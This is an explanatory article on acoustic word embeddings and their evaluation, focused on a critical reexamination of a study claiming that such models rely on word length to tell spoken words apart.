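# Word length as a shortcut in speech embedding models

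## Spoken-word embeddings and how they are tested

An acoustic word embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers, or vector, that a program computes from a recording of one spoken word. Two recordings of the same word should give nearly the same vector, and recordings of different words should give vectors that are further apart. Engineers use these embeddings to search audio for keywords, and some cognitive scientists treat the models that produce them as models of human word recognition. Unlike text embeddings, which place words of similar meaning close together, acoustic embeddings represent only sound, so "night" should be close to "knight" and far from "evening".

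In *Analyzing the Representational Geometry of Acoustic Word Embeddings*, Abdullah and Klakow (2023) found that words with more phonemes (speech sounds) tend to be better separated from other words, and concluded that most of their models rely on word length to tell words apart. Whether the finding supports that conclusion depends on what information the embeddings contain and what the usual tests measure.

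No two recordings of a word are alike. Speakers differ in vocal tract, gender, age and dialect, and the same speaker pronounces a word differently from one sentence to the next. Speaking rate also varies, which changes how long the word lasts. A text model can store one vector per word, but a speech model has to compute a new one for every recording. A word type is an item of the vocabulary, and a word token is one recording of it. The effect of context on a token's vector can be large. When Sanabria, Tang and Goldwater (2022) plotted their vectors for the word "asked" in *Analyzing Acoustic Word Embeddings from Pre-trained Self-supervised Speech Models*, the tokens fell into three groups that corresponded to the word that came next.

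Varying duration complicates search. Speech programs cut sound into frames, short slices of about 25 milliseconds, and two tokens rarely have the same number of them. The classical remedy, dynamic time warping, stretches or squeezes parts of one recording to fit the other as closely as possible, and takes the remaining mismatch as the distance. Levin, Henry and colleagues (2013), in *Fixed-Dimensional Acoustic Embeddings of Variable-Length Segments in Low-Resource Settings*, criticize warping because it often misjudges similarity, partly because long sounds such as vowels weigh too heavily. They also criticize it as slow, since the work grows with the product of the two durations and the number of features per frame. Comparing words of 60 and 80 frames with 39 features per frame takes some 187,000 elementary steps, while comparing two vectors of 512 numbers takes about 500. In *Truly Unsupervised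 Acoustic Word Embeddings Using Weak Top-Down Constraints in Encoder-Decoder Models*, Kamper (2018) reports that the vectors took half a minute on one processor core and warping took more than an hour on twenty.

The saving matters most for languages that have no speech recogniser. Herreilers, Jacobs and Niesler (2025), in *Low-resource keyword spotting using contrastively trained transformer acoustic word embeddings*, searched radio broadcasts in Luganda and Bambara for keywords. The United Nations has funded this kind of monitoring to inform relief work. The user supplies recordings of a keyword. The broadcasts have no marked word boundaries, so the system slides windows of 10 to 65 frames along them, turns each window into a vector, and reports a match where a vector is close enough to the keyword's. On Luganda, the best embedding scored 65.3 out of 100 for retrieval, compared with 24.3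 for a baseline that used time warping.

### Two ways to make the vector

One way to make a spoken-word embedding is to train an encoder, a neural network that takes the frames of a word token and outputs a single vector. Abdullah and Klakow trained theirs on about 39,400 tokens of read American English, with 512 numbers per vector. They compared four training objectives, each a different definition of the error that training is meant to reduce.

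An autoencoder pairs the encoder with a decoder, a second network that has to rebuild the original recording from the vector. The training objective doesn't refer to words, so it favors keeping any information that helps the reconstruction, including the speaker's voice.

A correspondence autoencoder is instead trained to take one token of a word and produce another token of the same word. If the two tokens differ in speaker and recording channel, encoding those details helps little, so the vector should come to hold what the tokens have in common. Kamper obtained the training pairs without transcripts, using a program that looks for recurring stretches in unlabelled audio.

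The phonologically guided encoder feeds a decoder that outputs the word's phonemes in order. Every token of "cat" therefore has the same three-phoneme target, however slowly the speaker said it.

A contrastive encoder has no decoder at all. Its error is a matter of distances:

$$J = \max[0,\; m + d(e, e_+) - d(e, e_-)]$$

Here $e$ is the vector of one token, $e_+$ that of another token of the same word, $e_-$ that of a nearby token of a different word, and $m$ a margin, which Abdullah and Klakow set to 0.4. If $e_+$ is at distance 0.3 from $e$ and $e_-$ is at distance 0.5, the error is 0.2. The error is zero when $e_-$ is at least 0.4 further from $e$ than $e_+$ is, so training moves tokens of the same word closer together and tokens of different words further apart.

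The alternative to all of these needs no training on words. Self-supervised speech models such as HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 learn from large amounts of unlabelled audio, by predicting stretches that the training procedure has hidden. They output one vector per frame, and each frame's vector depends on the surrounding speech as well. Mean pooling takes the average of these vectors from the start of the word to its end, as in the formula from *Emergent morpho-phonological representations in self-supervised speech models* (2025), here slightly simplified:

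$$f(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} z^{(o+t)}$$

where $o$ is the frame at which the word begins, $N$ the number of frames in it, and $z$ the vector of a single frame. A word of 20 frames and a word of 60 both end up as one vector of the same size.

Sanabria and colleagues looked at five words that contain the same four phones in different orders, as "task", "cast" and "cats" do. HuBERT's averages formed a separate cluster for each word, even though averaging ignores order. Presumably each frame's vector already carries some information about its neighbours. Performance can depend heavily on the model, as Pasad, Chien and colleagues found when they compared ten in *What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?* The averages from the different models correlated about equally well with word identity, but the best model was far better than the worst at telling words apart by distance.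 A vector can therefore contain information that hardly affects its distances to other vectors. Pasad and colleagues suggest that wav2vec 2.0, for one, spreads word information across frames in a way that averages and simple distances do not reveal.

### Cosine distance and the same-different task

The usual distance between two vectors $a$ and $b$ is the cosine distance,

$$d(a,b) = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

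which is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they stand at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Magnitude plays no part. If one summed the frames of a word instead of averaging them, longer words would tend to get larger vectors, but every cosine distance would stay as it was. Duration can affect such a distance only through the direction of the vector.

The standard test is the same-different task, which Carlin, Thomas and colleagues (2011) introduced in *Rapid evaluation of speech representations for spoken term discovery* to judge speech representations without building a recogniser. The tester measures the distance between every pair of tokens in a test set and declares a pair "same word" if the distance falls below a threshold. Precision is the share of declared pairs that are the same word, and recall is the share of all same-word pairs that fall below the threshold.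 Raising the threshold traces out a precision-recall curve, and the area under it is the average precision.

To illustrate the arithmetic, we can use two tokens of "cat" and two of "category", with invented distances, and rank the six pairs from closest to furthest.

| Rank | Pair | Distance | Same word? | Precision down to this rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat 1, cat 2 | 0.10 | yes | 1/1 |
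| 2 | cat 2, category 1 | 0.18 | no | 1/2 |
| 3 | category 1, category 2 | 0.25 | yes | 2/3 |
| 4 | cat 2, category 2 | 0.40 | no | 2/4 |
| 5 | cat 1, category 1 | 0.55 | no | 2/5 |
| 6 | cat 1, category 2 | 0.60 | no | 2/6 |

Average precision is the mean of the precision values at the ranks where a same-word pair appears, which here is (1 + 2/3) / 2, or 0.83. The different-word pair at rank 2 lowers the score because it comes before a same-word pair. The order of the last three pairs doesn't affect the score.

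Papers often call the result mean average precision (MAP), but they use the name for two different calculations. Levin and colleagues put all pairs into one ranking, as in the table. *GSLM2* (2026) instead uses each token in turn as a query, ranks the other tokens against it, and averages the scores over all queries. For the four tokens above, that gives 0.875 instead of 0.83, so comparing scores from different papers requires care. Chance is also much lower than in the toy case, because few pairs in a real test set are the same word. In *GSLM2*, chance is 0.56%.

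With automatically discovered word pairs, Kamper's autoencoder scored 24.8% on conversational English and his correspondence autoencoder scored 32.2%, compared with 35.9% for time warping. Using true pairs instead raised the correspondence autoencoder's score on the validation data from 31.7% to 51.1%. In Abdullah and Klakow's comparison of four objectives, the contrastive encoders did best, which is unsurprising because only their objective works directly on the distances the test measures.

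Test sets for this task usually leave out short words. Levin and colleagues kept only words with at least six letters and a duration of at least half a second, 11,024 tokens in all. Sanabria and colleagues required at least five letters and half a second, and Pasad and colleagues used segments lasting between half a second and two seconds. Durations within such a set can still differ by a factor of four. Schatz, Peddinti and colleagues objected in *Evaluating speech features with the Minimal-Pair ABX task* that the mix of short and long words in a corpus influences the same-different result.

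### The ABX task

The ABX task comes from experiments on human perception. It uses three recordings, A, B and X, where X matches A in the property being tested and B does not. A representation passes if X lies closer to A than to B. *Unsupervised feature learning for speech using correspondence and Siamese networks* (Last, Engelbrecht and Kamper, 2020) used a version in which A might be "bag" and B "bug" from one speaker, and X "bag" from another. Because A and B share a speaker, the voice can't help a model choose between them. The score is the error rate over all such triplets, and guessing gives 50%. The toy distances above contain one failure, in which X is category 1, A is category 2 and B is cat 2, but X lies closer to B.

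The task is useful because it allows control over everything else. *fastabx* (Poli, Chemla and Dupoux, 2025) describes it with three conditions. The test is ON the attribute that A and X share and B lacks, BY any attribute that all three share, and ACROSS any attribute that A and B share but X does not. The example with "bag" is ON phoneme, BY context, ACROSS speaker. The software accepts any labels, so a user could label each token with its phoneme count and test words BY phoneme count. A, B and X would then have the same number of phonemes, so a difference in that number could not reveal the answer.

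The two tests do not always rank methods the same way. In *Evaluating the reliability of acoustic speech embeddings*, Algayres, Zaiem and colleagues (2020) scored 17 embedding methods in five languages on both tests. When they excluded the near-perfect reference method, either score accounted for only 45% of the variance in the other. One of their autoencoders had an ABX error of 4.6% and a MAP of 13.6%, while a hand-made embedding with no training did worse on ABX (10.3%) but better on MAP (22.8%). They considered whether average segment length, among other things, might explain such reversals, but found no grouping that explained the results as a whole.

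### Phoneme count, duration and shortcuts

"Word length" can mean phoneme count or duration. Phoneme count is the number of speech sounds in a word's dictionary pronunciation, three for "cat" and eight for "category", and it is the same every time the word is spoken. Duration is how long one spoken instance lasts. Words with more phonemes usually last longer, but a slow "cat" may last longer than a fast "category".

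Suppose the two "cat" tokens in the table last 300 and 620 milliseconds, and the two "category" tokens last 560 and 800. Ranking the pairs by duration alone, smallest difference first, puts the slow "cat" and the fast "category" at the top. Average precision is then 0.37, worse than a random order would give on average. Ranking by difference in phoneme count puts both same-word pairs first and gives an average precision of 1, but it would fail as soon as the set included "dog", which also has three phonemes. Duration can be measured directly from the recording, but a model can get phoneme count only through duration or by registering the sounds themselves.

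A shortcut is a property that correlates with the right answer in the test data and lets a model score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. Phoneme count is a shortcut in the toy set. But calling word length a shortcut for a real model combines three claims that need different evidence.

Word length is *encoded* in an embedding if one can recover it from the vector. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a simple classifier or regression trained on finished embeddings, here to predict the duration or phoneme count of new tokens. The probe's success has to be measured against a control because, as Pasad and colleagues note, choices in a probe's design make its scores hard to interpret. Information may also remain in the vectors when a probe fails to recover it. *Asymmetric Correspondence Learning for Lexical and Style Embeddings* (Whealing, Gaizauskas and Hain, 2026)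 describes vectors meant to hold only speaking style. A linear probe identified the word in just 0.17% of cases, but substantial variance between words remained in the vectors.

A model uses length if its success in telling words apart depends on it. A correlation cannot establish this dependence. Testing for it requires stretching a recording while keeping the word the same, removing length information from the vectors and rerunning the test, or at least restricting the test to pairs of equal length and measuring how much the score drops.

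The claim that length *suffices* is about the benchmark and doesn't require a speech model. The evidence for it is a surface baseline, which is the score of a predictor that receives only the durations, for example, as in the ranking of the four tokens above.

If a model uses word length, its vectors must encode length in some form, though perhaps not one that a linear probe can find. That is the only safe inference among three claims: that the vectors encode length, that the model uses it, and that durations alone could solve the test. A vector may encode duration in a direction that barely affects cosine distance, and a model may rely on phonemes even in a test that durations alone could solve. A model that depends on length may also lose accuracy when length is held fixed, even if a predictor with only the durations would do badly.

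## The study that linked phoneme count to discriminability

Abdullah and Klakow conclude that the models use word length, and their evidence is a table of correlations. They presented the study in December 2022 at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting neural networks for language. Length was a side question. They mainly wanted to know how the training objective and the type of network shape the arrangement of the vectors, and found that the objective matters more.

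The recordings come from LibriSpeech, a public collection of audiobooks read in English. Abdullah and Klakow drew about 39,400 word tokens from 384 speakers for training and about 9,700 tokens from 128 other speakers for evaluation. They kept the sets this small to match earlier work on languages with little recorded speech. An alignment program located each word in the recordings, and a second program derived its phonemes from the spelling. Each form of a word counts as a separate word, as with "made", "making" and "maker", so a good encoder has to distinguish even "position" from "positions".

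Combining four objectives with two kinds of encoder gives eight models. A recurrent encoder reads the frames in order and updates a running summary, which becomes the embedding after the last frame. It could in principle count the frames. A convolutional encoder slides small filters along the frames and averages their outputs over the word. This averaging divides out the number of frames, as mean pooling does, although the duration of individual sounds can still affect the filter outputs.

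### A separation score for each word type

The same-different task gives one score per model. To find out which words a model separates well, Abdullah and Klakow needed a score for each word type, so they adapted a measure used in neuroscience.

*Inferring exemplar discriminability in brain representations* (Nili, Walther and colleagues, 2020) examines ways to test whether a brain region responds differently to different images, such as two faces. Volunteers see each image several times while a scanner records the pattern of brain activity. The exemplar discriminability index is the average dissimilarity between responses to different images minus the average dissimilarity between repeated responses to the same image. The subtraction corrects for noise, which makes even responses to the same image differ. Because the usual dissimilarity measures can't be negative, noise alone makes the average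 dissimilarity between responses to different images greater than zero. If the region does not distinguish the images, the two averages should be about equal and the index close to zero.

In the category discriminability index (CDI), word types take the place of images, and tokens take the place of repeated responses. The score is the mean distance from a word's tokens to tokens of other words, minus the mean distance among its own tokens:

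$$\mathrm{CDI}(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{e_i \in C}\;\frac{1}{|C|-1}\sum_{\substack{e_j \in C \\ j \neq i}} \big[\,d(e_i,\tilde{e}_j) - d(e_i,e_j)\,\big]$$

Here $C$ is the set of vectors for the tokens of one word type, $|C|$ is its size, $e_i$ and $e_j$ are two vectors in it, $\tilde{e}_j$ is the vector of a token sampled from a different word type, and $d$ is the cosine distance. A high value means the word's vectors form a tight cluster, lie far from those of other words, or both.

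The printed formula lacks the factor $1/(|C|-1)$, so it sums the differences for each token, whereas the version above averages them. Abdullah and Klakow seem to have computed the average, however. They give the range of the index as −1 to 1, which a sum would exceed for a word with many well-separated tokens. A sum also grows with the number of tokens, so it should correlate strongly with word frequency, but the frequency correlations they report are all small. Abdullah's doctoral thesis, *The Representation of Speech Variability and Variation in Deep Neural Networks* (2024), repeats the sum but omits the range. Even the average could fall outside −1 to 1, since cosine distance goes up to 2, but only if the vectors of different words pointed in opposite directions. In the contrastive encoders, which separate words most, these vectors are on average at right angles, a distance of 1.

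This example reuses the toy tokens of "cat" and "category" from the same-different example and adds a third token of "category". The distances are still invented.

| | cat 1 | cat 2 | category 1 | category 2 | category 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat 1 | – | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| cat 2 | 0.10 | – | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| category 1 | 0.55 | 0.18 | – | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| category 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.25 | – | 0.20 |
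| category 3 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 | – |

The six distances between a "cat" token and a "category" token average 0.50. The two tokens of "cat" are 0.10 apart, so the CDI of "cat" is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. The three tokens of "category" are on average 0.25 apart, so its CDI is 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25. With the printed sum, "cat" would keep its CDI of 0.40, because each of its tokens has only one partner, but the CDI of "category" would double to 2 × 0.25 = 0.50, because each of its tokens has two. "Category" would then score higher than "cat" only because it has one more recording.

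In this example, "cat" scores higher only because its tokens lie closer together, since the distance between the two word types is the same for both. In a full vocabulary, a word can also score high because it lies far from all the others, and the CDI does not distinguish the two cases. Nili and colleagues similarly caution that the original index is affected by differences in how variable the responses to each image are, which makes it harder to interpret. If words with more phonemes have a higher CDI, their tokens may be more alike, or the words may have fewer close neighbours.

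Abdullah and Klakow computed the CDI on the training words, averaged it over all word types for each model, and compared the result with the model's MAP on the evaluation speakers. The correlation was 0.90, so models that separate their training words well also tend to do well on unfamiliar voices. Because this compares whole models, it does not establish that the words with the highest CDI within one model are the ones it gets right in the same-different test.

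Distances are also hard to compare across models. Abdullah and Klakow measured how evenly each model spreads its vectors over the 512 dimensions, on a scale from 0 (all variation along one line) to 1 (equal variation in every direction). No model scored above 0.095. An untrained convolutional encoder gave nearly every pair of words a cosine similarity close to 1, so all its distances were near zero and its CDI had to be near zero too. Abdullah and Klakow warn that comparing models by absolute cosine distance leads to inaccurate conclusions. This warning applies to the 0.90, but much less to correlations across the words of a single model, because a correlation stays the same when every value is multiplied by the same number.

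### Three predictors of separation

Abdullah and Klakow tested two possible explanations for why a model separates some words better than others. The first is exposure during training. A word with many training tokens gives the encoder more chances to learn which variation to ignore, so its cluster should be tighter. They measured exposure by frequency, the number of tokens a word type has in the training set.

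The other idea is acoustic distinctiveness. A word that sounds like few others should be easier to tell apart from them. They measured distinctiveness in two ways, the first of which was phoneme count. The number of possible sound sequences grows quickly with length, so a long word is less likely to have a close neighbor. "Cat" is one sound away from "bat", "cut", "cap" and many other words, while "category" is one sound away from almost none. They used phoneme count as a proxy for how unusual a word sounds, and only later, when interpreting the results, treated it as a property that the models might detect.

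The second measure, phonological information content, takes into account that some sound sequences are more common than others:

$$\mathrm{PIC}(\varphi) = -\sum_{i=1}^{\tau} \log p(\varphi_i \mid \varphi_{<i})$$

The word $\varphi$ consists of $\tau$ phonemes, and $p(\varphi_i \mid \varphi_{<i})$ is the probability of the $i$-th phoneme given those before it. Abdullah and Klakow estimated these probabilities from counts over the training vocabulary with a trigram model, which uses only the previous two phonemes. If the three phonemes of "cat" have probabilities of 1/8, 1/4 and 1/4, the word has 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 bits of information, using base-2 logarithms. Another three-phoneme word, built from rarer combinations with probabilities of 1/32, 1/8 and 1/16, has 5 + 3 + 4 = 12 bits, although its phoneme count is the same. The two measures of distinctiveness still overlap a good deal, because each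 additional phoneme adds to the information content. A word with eight phonemes of 2 bits each has 16 bits.

### The correlations

For each model, Abdullah and Klakow correlated the CDI of the word types with each of the three predictors. The table also shows the squared correlation for phoneme count, which is the share of the variance in CDI that a linear relationship with phoneme count accounts for. The last column gives each model's MAP, averaged over six training runs.

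| Objective | Encoder | Frequency | Phoneme count | Information content | Variance accounted for by phoneme count | MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | convolutional | −0.081 | 0.315 | 0.263 | 9.9% | 13.7% |
| Autoencoder | recurrent | −0.087 | 0.357 | 0.306 | 12.7% | 18.3% |
| Correspondence autoencoder | convolutional | 0.021 | 0.376 | 0.274 | 14.1% | 50.5% |
| Correspondence autoencoder | recurrent | 0.077 | 0.447 | 0.359 | 20.0% | 64.6% |
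| Phonologically guided | convolutional | 0.035 | 0.039 | −0.011 | 0.2% | 59.5% |
| Phonologically guided | recurrent | −0.043 | 0.325 | 0.263 | 10.6% | 70.4% |
| Contrastive | convolutional | 0.131 | 0.075 | 0.031 | 0.6% | 67.6% |
| Contrastive | recurrent | 0.109 | 0.100 | 0.030 | 1.0% | 74.2% |

All eight correlations with phoneme count are positive and statistically significant, but the sample is large enough for even very weak correlations to be significant. The one for the convolutional phonologically guided encoder accounts for only a fifth of one per cent of the variance. Abdullah and Klakow do not state how many word types they used, but the significance levels give a range. A correlation of 0.039 passes the 5% threshold and one of 0.035 does not, which under the usual two-sided test implies roughly 2,500 to 3,200 word types, or 12 to 16 tokens per type on average.

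In five of the eight models, the correlation with phoneme count lies between 0.315 and 0.447. The largest value is for the recurrent correspondence autoencoder, where a word one standard deviation above the average in phoneme count tends to have a CDI about 0.45 standard deviations above average. This is a clear tendency, but phoneme count still explains only about a fifth of the variance in that model's CDI. Some of the remaining variance must be noise, because the CDI of a word with only a few tokens is a rough estimate. This noise pulls correlations towards zero, so the true association may be somewhat stronger than the values in the table.

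For every objective, the recurrent encoder has a higher correlation than the convolutional one. This would fit the idea that a network that reads frame by frame can track duration more easily than one that averages over time. But the recurrent encoder also has a higher MAP each time, and the table can't separate the two differences.

The correlation also does not track performance across models. The plain autoencoders hardly discriminate words, with MAP below 20%, but phoneme count correlates with their CDI about as strongly as it does in the recurrent phonologically guided encoder, whose MAP is 70.4%. The correlation is 0.1 or less in the two contrastive encoders, one of which performs best of all the models, so a model can discriminate words well even when this correlation is weak.

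Frequency was a poor predictor, which surprised Abdullah and Klakow. Their later explanation is that frequent words tend to be short and short words have more similar-sounding neighbours, so the greater risk of confusion may offset the benefit of exposure. The signs in the table roughly fit this explanation. The correlation with frequency is negative in the autoencoders, whose objective does not use word identity and so gains little from repeated tokens of a word. It is positive in the contrastive encoders, where it exceeds the correlation with phoneme count. If the explanation is right, the individual correlations in the table also mix the effects of several related properties.

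### From phoneme count to reliance on length

Abdullah and Klakow had also expected information content to do better than phoneme count, since it reflects which sounds a word contains as well as how many, but it does worse in every row. They cite *A phonetic model of non-native spoken word processing* (2021), by Matusevych, Kamper and colleagues, as earlier evidence that autoencoder embeddings encode duration. A year before that paper, *Analyzing autoencoder-based acoustic word embeddings* (2020), by Matusevych, Kamper and Goldwater, found that such embeddings in six languages preserve some information about a word's absolute duration. Abdullah and Klakow suggest, based on the encoded duration and the correlations together, that their models "exploit and rely on acoustic word length" when telling words apart. They add that length is arguably easier to learn from the signal than the regularities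 of a language's sound sequences.

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Words with more phonemes have a higher CDI in most of the models.
2. Information content, which also captures how unusual the sounds are, predicts CDI less well than phoneme count alone.
3. Embeddings of a related kind encode duration.
4. Length is easier to pick up from the signal than phonological structure.
5. So most of the models use length to discriminate between words.

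The meaning of "length" changes between the first step and the last. The table contains phoneme counts, which come from a transcription. "Acoustic word length", the feature that the models supposedly exploit, is a property of the recording and most naturally means duration. The third step connects the two, but the study did not measure the duration of any token or relate it to CDI. The results section presents the models' reliance on length as something the findings suggest, but the conclusion states plainly that most models "rely on word length". Abdullah repeats both formulations in the thesis.

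The second step depends on how accurate the estimates of information content are. English has around 40 phonemes, which allow some 64,000 sequences of three. If the training vocabulary has about 3,000 word types with six phonemes each, it supplies only about 18,000 phonemes for estimating their probabilities. Many of the estimates must be unreliable, which weakens any correlation with information content. Information content could therefore predict discriminability less well than phoneme count does, even if the models were quite sensitive to unusual sound sequences.

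Abdullah and Klakow also averaged the vectors of each word type and listed the ten types closest to each of six sample words. In the recurrent correspondence autoencoder, where phoneme count has its strongest correlation, the third-nearest neighbour of "intellectual" is "uncomfortable". It ranks ahead of "intelligent", and "intellect" isn't among the ten. One might expect this if length strongly affected the distances. But the two nearest words, "individual" and "introduction", share their opening sounds with "intellectual", and in the convolutional autoencoder the fourth-nearest neighbour is "newton", which is far shorter. Abdullah and Klakow instead take the lists as a sign that the models tend to place words that begin alike close together. The lists can illustrate an effect of length, but six sample words are too few to establish it.

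### The contrastive exception

Abdullah and Klakow hypothesize that the correlations are low in the contrastive encoders because the contrastive margin forces the encoder to separate all word types, whatever their other properties. The three objectives that use a decoder have no equivalent of this margin.

The details of the training make this plausible. For each token, the procedure picks the closest token of a different word in the current batch as the one to push away. Training therefore mainly separates words with close competitors, which tend to be short, and this should shrink the advantage of long words. The CDI is also computed from the training words, whose distances the contrastive objective has adjusted. Phoneme count might correlate more strongly with separation in words outside the training set, but Abdullah and Klakow did not examine this.

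Their hypothesis does not account for the convolutional phonologically guided encoder. This model has a decoder and no margin, so its correlation with phoneme count should resemble those of the other decoder-based models, which are all above 0.3. Instead it is 0.039, lower than in either contrastive encoder. Abdullah and Klakow mention the exception without explaining it. The same objective with a recurrent encoder gives 0.325, so the difference has to come from the encoder or from its interaction with the objective. This is hard to reconcile with their general finding that the objective shapes the vectors more than the type of network does.

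### Analyses still to be done

Abdullah and Klakow recommend that future work use linear mixed-effects models to examine how frequency, phoneme count and phonological neighbourhood density jointly affect CDI. Neighbourhood density is the number of words that sound nearly the same as a given word, usually those that differ by one phoneme. A mixed-effects model is a regression that includes several predictors at once and accounts for groups of related observations, such as scores for the same word type from different models. It could estimate whether words with more phonemes still have a higher CDI when frequency and neighbourhood density are held constant. The table cannot show this because it treats each predictor separately and omits neighbourhood density. The thesis repeats the recommendation but does not include the analysis.

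They also propose applying their methods to self-supervised speech models such as wav2vec. There appears to be no published replication of the phoneme-count analysis on such models. In the closest work, Sanabria and colleagues measured how well averaged HuBERT vectors do on the same-different task as a whole, and *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (2026) reports that HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 encode substantial information about a word's identity within the word's own frames. Neither result shows whether these models separate words with more phonemes better. The correlations in the table come from encoders trained on fewer than 40,000 tokens of one corpus of read English, and they may or may not hold for networks trained on far more speech without marked word boundaries.

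## Two explanations of the same correlation

Suppose a model separates "category" from other words better than it separates "cat". The cue explanation is that the model uses word length, and "category" stands out because most words are shorter. The ease explanation is that the model uses only phonemes, and words with more phonemes are easier to tell apart. Hardly any other word sounds like "category".

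Abdullah and Klakow use both explanations. They chose phoneme count as a predictor based on the ease explanation, but they interpret the resulting correlation as reliance on length. Both explanations could be true of the same model. However, ease alone would produce a positive correlation, so the correlation is not evidence of reliance on length unless one can rule out ease or estimate how much it contributes.

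### Neighbours, length and frequency

Psycholinguists usually measure how confusable a word is by counting its neighbours, the words that differ from it by one replaced, added or deleted phoneme. In *Phonetic categorization in phonological lexical neighborhoods*, "bake" has 38 neighbours, including "take", "brake" and "ache".

Gahl and Strand (2016), in *Many neighborhoods*, note that researchers sometimes define neighbours as words that sound similar and sometimes as words that differ by one segment. They add that the two definitions can lead to different conclusions about where an effect comes from. The distinction matters for speech embeddings because the model receives sound, while the neighbour count comes from a dictionary. "Bat" is acoustically closer to "pat" than to "sat", but each counts as one neighbour of "bat".

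Words with more phonemes have fewer neighbours. In *Methods for Minimizing the Confounding Effects of Word Length*, Storkel found a correlation of −0.60 between phoneme count and number of neighbours in a database of 19,290 English words. The relationship is not linear, and the median number of neighbours is zero among words of six or more phonemes, which make up about three fifths of the database. In *CLEARPOND*, Marian, Bartolotti and colleagues (2012) counted neighbours for the 27,751 most frequent words in each of five languages. English words have 6.09 phonemes and 5.49 neighbours on average, but 31% have no neighbours. The average number of neighbours ranges from 2.63 in Spanish to 10.32 in French, where many words are pronounced identically. If ease explains the correlation, its size could therefore depend on the language.

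Frequent words also tend to be short (Zipf 1935, cited by Storkel). *Phonotactic Complexity and its Trade-offs* (Pimentel, Roark and Cotterell, 2020) cites a finding by Mahowald and colleagues that, in nearly all of 96 languages, frequent words consist of more probable letter sequences than rarer words of the same length. A typical frequent word is therefore short, has common letter sequences and has many neighbours, so a correlation with any one of these properties partly reflects the others.

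Research on human listeners has the same problem. In an experiment by Pitt and Samuel (2006), listeners heard words whose last sound was between "s" and "sh", and had to say which it was. The rest of the word influenced their answers by 26% for one-syllable words and 40% for three-syllable words. Pitt and Samuel concluded that longer words activate a listener's memory of the word more strongly. But Vitevitch, Stamer and Sereno (2008), in *Word Length and Lexical Competition*, counted the neighbours of these words and found an average of 13.8 for the short ones and none for the long ones, so the difference could just as well come from short words competing with their neighbours.

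Vitevitch and colleagues then held length fixed. They chose 56 two-syllable words, half with about 12 neighbours and half with about 4, and matched the two groups in phoneme count (3.9 and 4.0) and duration (432 and 446 milliseconds). Listeners who heard the words in noise identified 80.3% of those with few neighbours and 77.1% of those with many. The difference was significant across listeners but not across words, so a different choice of words might not reproduce it. In a second experiment without noise, listeners had to decide quickly whether they had heard a real word. They were 13 milliseconds faster for words with few neighbours, a difference that was significant across both listeners and words.

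For English listeners, having few neighbours makes a word somewhat easier to recognise, even when it is no longer than the others. However, *Jiwar* (Alzahrani, 2025) reviews studies in which many neighbours typically slow the recognition of spoken words in English and French but speed it up in Spanish and Russian. These results show that how easily people recognise a word can vary independently of its length, but they can't replace a measurement on the models.

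### What a length reader and a phoneme reader predict

An illustration with invented numbers makes the difference between the explanations more concrete. Suppose the words of a vocabulary have between two and eight phonemes, in the shares given below, and a model represents only how many phonemes a word has. All tokens of a word then get the same vector, and the CDI of a word depends only on how much its phoneme count differs from that of a randomly chosen other word. For a two-phoneme word, the average difference is

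$$0.20\cdot1 + 0.25\cdot2 + 0.20\cdot3 + 0.12\cdot4 + 0.08\cdot5 + 0.05\cdot6 = 2.48$$

The table has the same calculation for every phoneme count, followed by two variations.

| Phonemes | Share of words | Length reader, difference in phonemes | Length reader, difference in doublings | Phoneme reader, phonemes to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 2.48 | 1.07 | 4.48 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0.60 | 4.58 |
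| 4 | 0.25 | 1.28 | 0.43 | 4.88 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 1.38 | 0.46 | 5.43 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 1.88 | 0.60 | 6.18 |
| 7 | 0.08 | 2.62 | 0.76 | 7.05 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 3.52 | 0.93 | 8.00 |
| Correlation with phoneme count | | 0.39 | −0.06 | 0.96 |

Plotted against phoneme count, the length reader's values form a U. The shortest and longest words are easy to separate from the others, and four-phoneme words are the hardest because so many words are about as long. The values still have a correlation of 0.39 with phoneme count because the distribution of word lengths has a longer tail toward long words. If the distribution were symmetric, the two sides of the U would cancel and the correlation would be zero.

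The correlation of 0.39 falls within the range that Abdullah and Klakow report for five of their models, but this is a coincidence, because the value depends on the invented shares and on how the model represents length. If the model represented ratios of length instead of differences, two and four phonemes would be as far apart as four and eight. The values in the column of doublings (differences between base-2 logarithms) would still form a U, but the correlation would be −0.06. A model can therefore rely only on length and still have no positive correlation between phoneme count and CDI.

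The lowest point of the U lies at the median length of the words used for comparison. If the comparison tokens are drawn at random from all recordings, more of them come from frequent words, which tend to be short. This moves the lowest point toward shorter lengths and makes the correlation more positive. If a model encodes duration instead of phoneme count, tokens of the same word would no longer have identical vectors. The duration of a long word can probably vary by more milliseconds than that of a short word, which would lower the CDI of long words.

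The last column describes a model that reads phonemes. If two words have no phoneme in common, changing one into the other takes as many single-phoneme edits as the longer word has phonemes. Averaged over the vocabulary, this number rises steadily from 4.48 to 8. Real words share sounds, and cosine distance has an upper limit, so the actual curve would be noisier and would probably level off. But there is no reason for it to start high, fall and rise again, as the length reader's curve does. Since a positive correlation fits either model, the shape of the curve could help distinguish them.

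A model that encodes only length would also confuse "cat" with "dog" as readily as with "cut". In a vocabulary of 3,000 words with the shares above, every four-phoneme word would have the same vector as about 750 others, so the model would score close to zero on the same-different task. The recurrent correspondence autoencoder, which has the highest correlation with phoneme count, has a MAP of 64.6%, so it must encode much more than length. The cue explanation is therefore credible only as a claim that length helps alongside other information.

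### Few neighbours may not be enough

The ease explanation also has a weakness, because the CDI compares a word with randomly sampled words, and hardly any of these are neighbours. Even if a word had 38 neighbours in a vocabulary of 3,000, they would make up only 1.3% of the comparisons. Moving all of them from a distance of 0.8 to 0 would lower the word's CDI by about 0.01. Neighbours matter far more in the same-different task, where a few wrong words at the top of the ranking can lower the score considerably.

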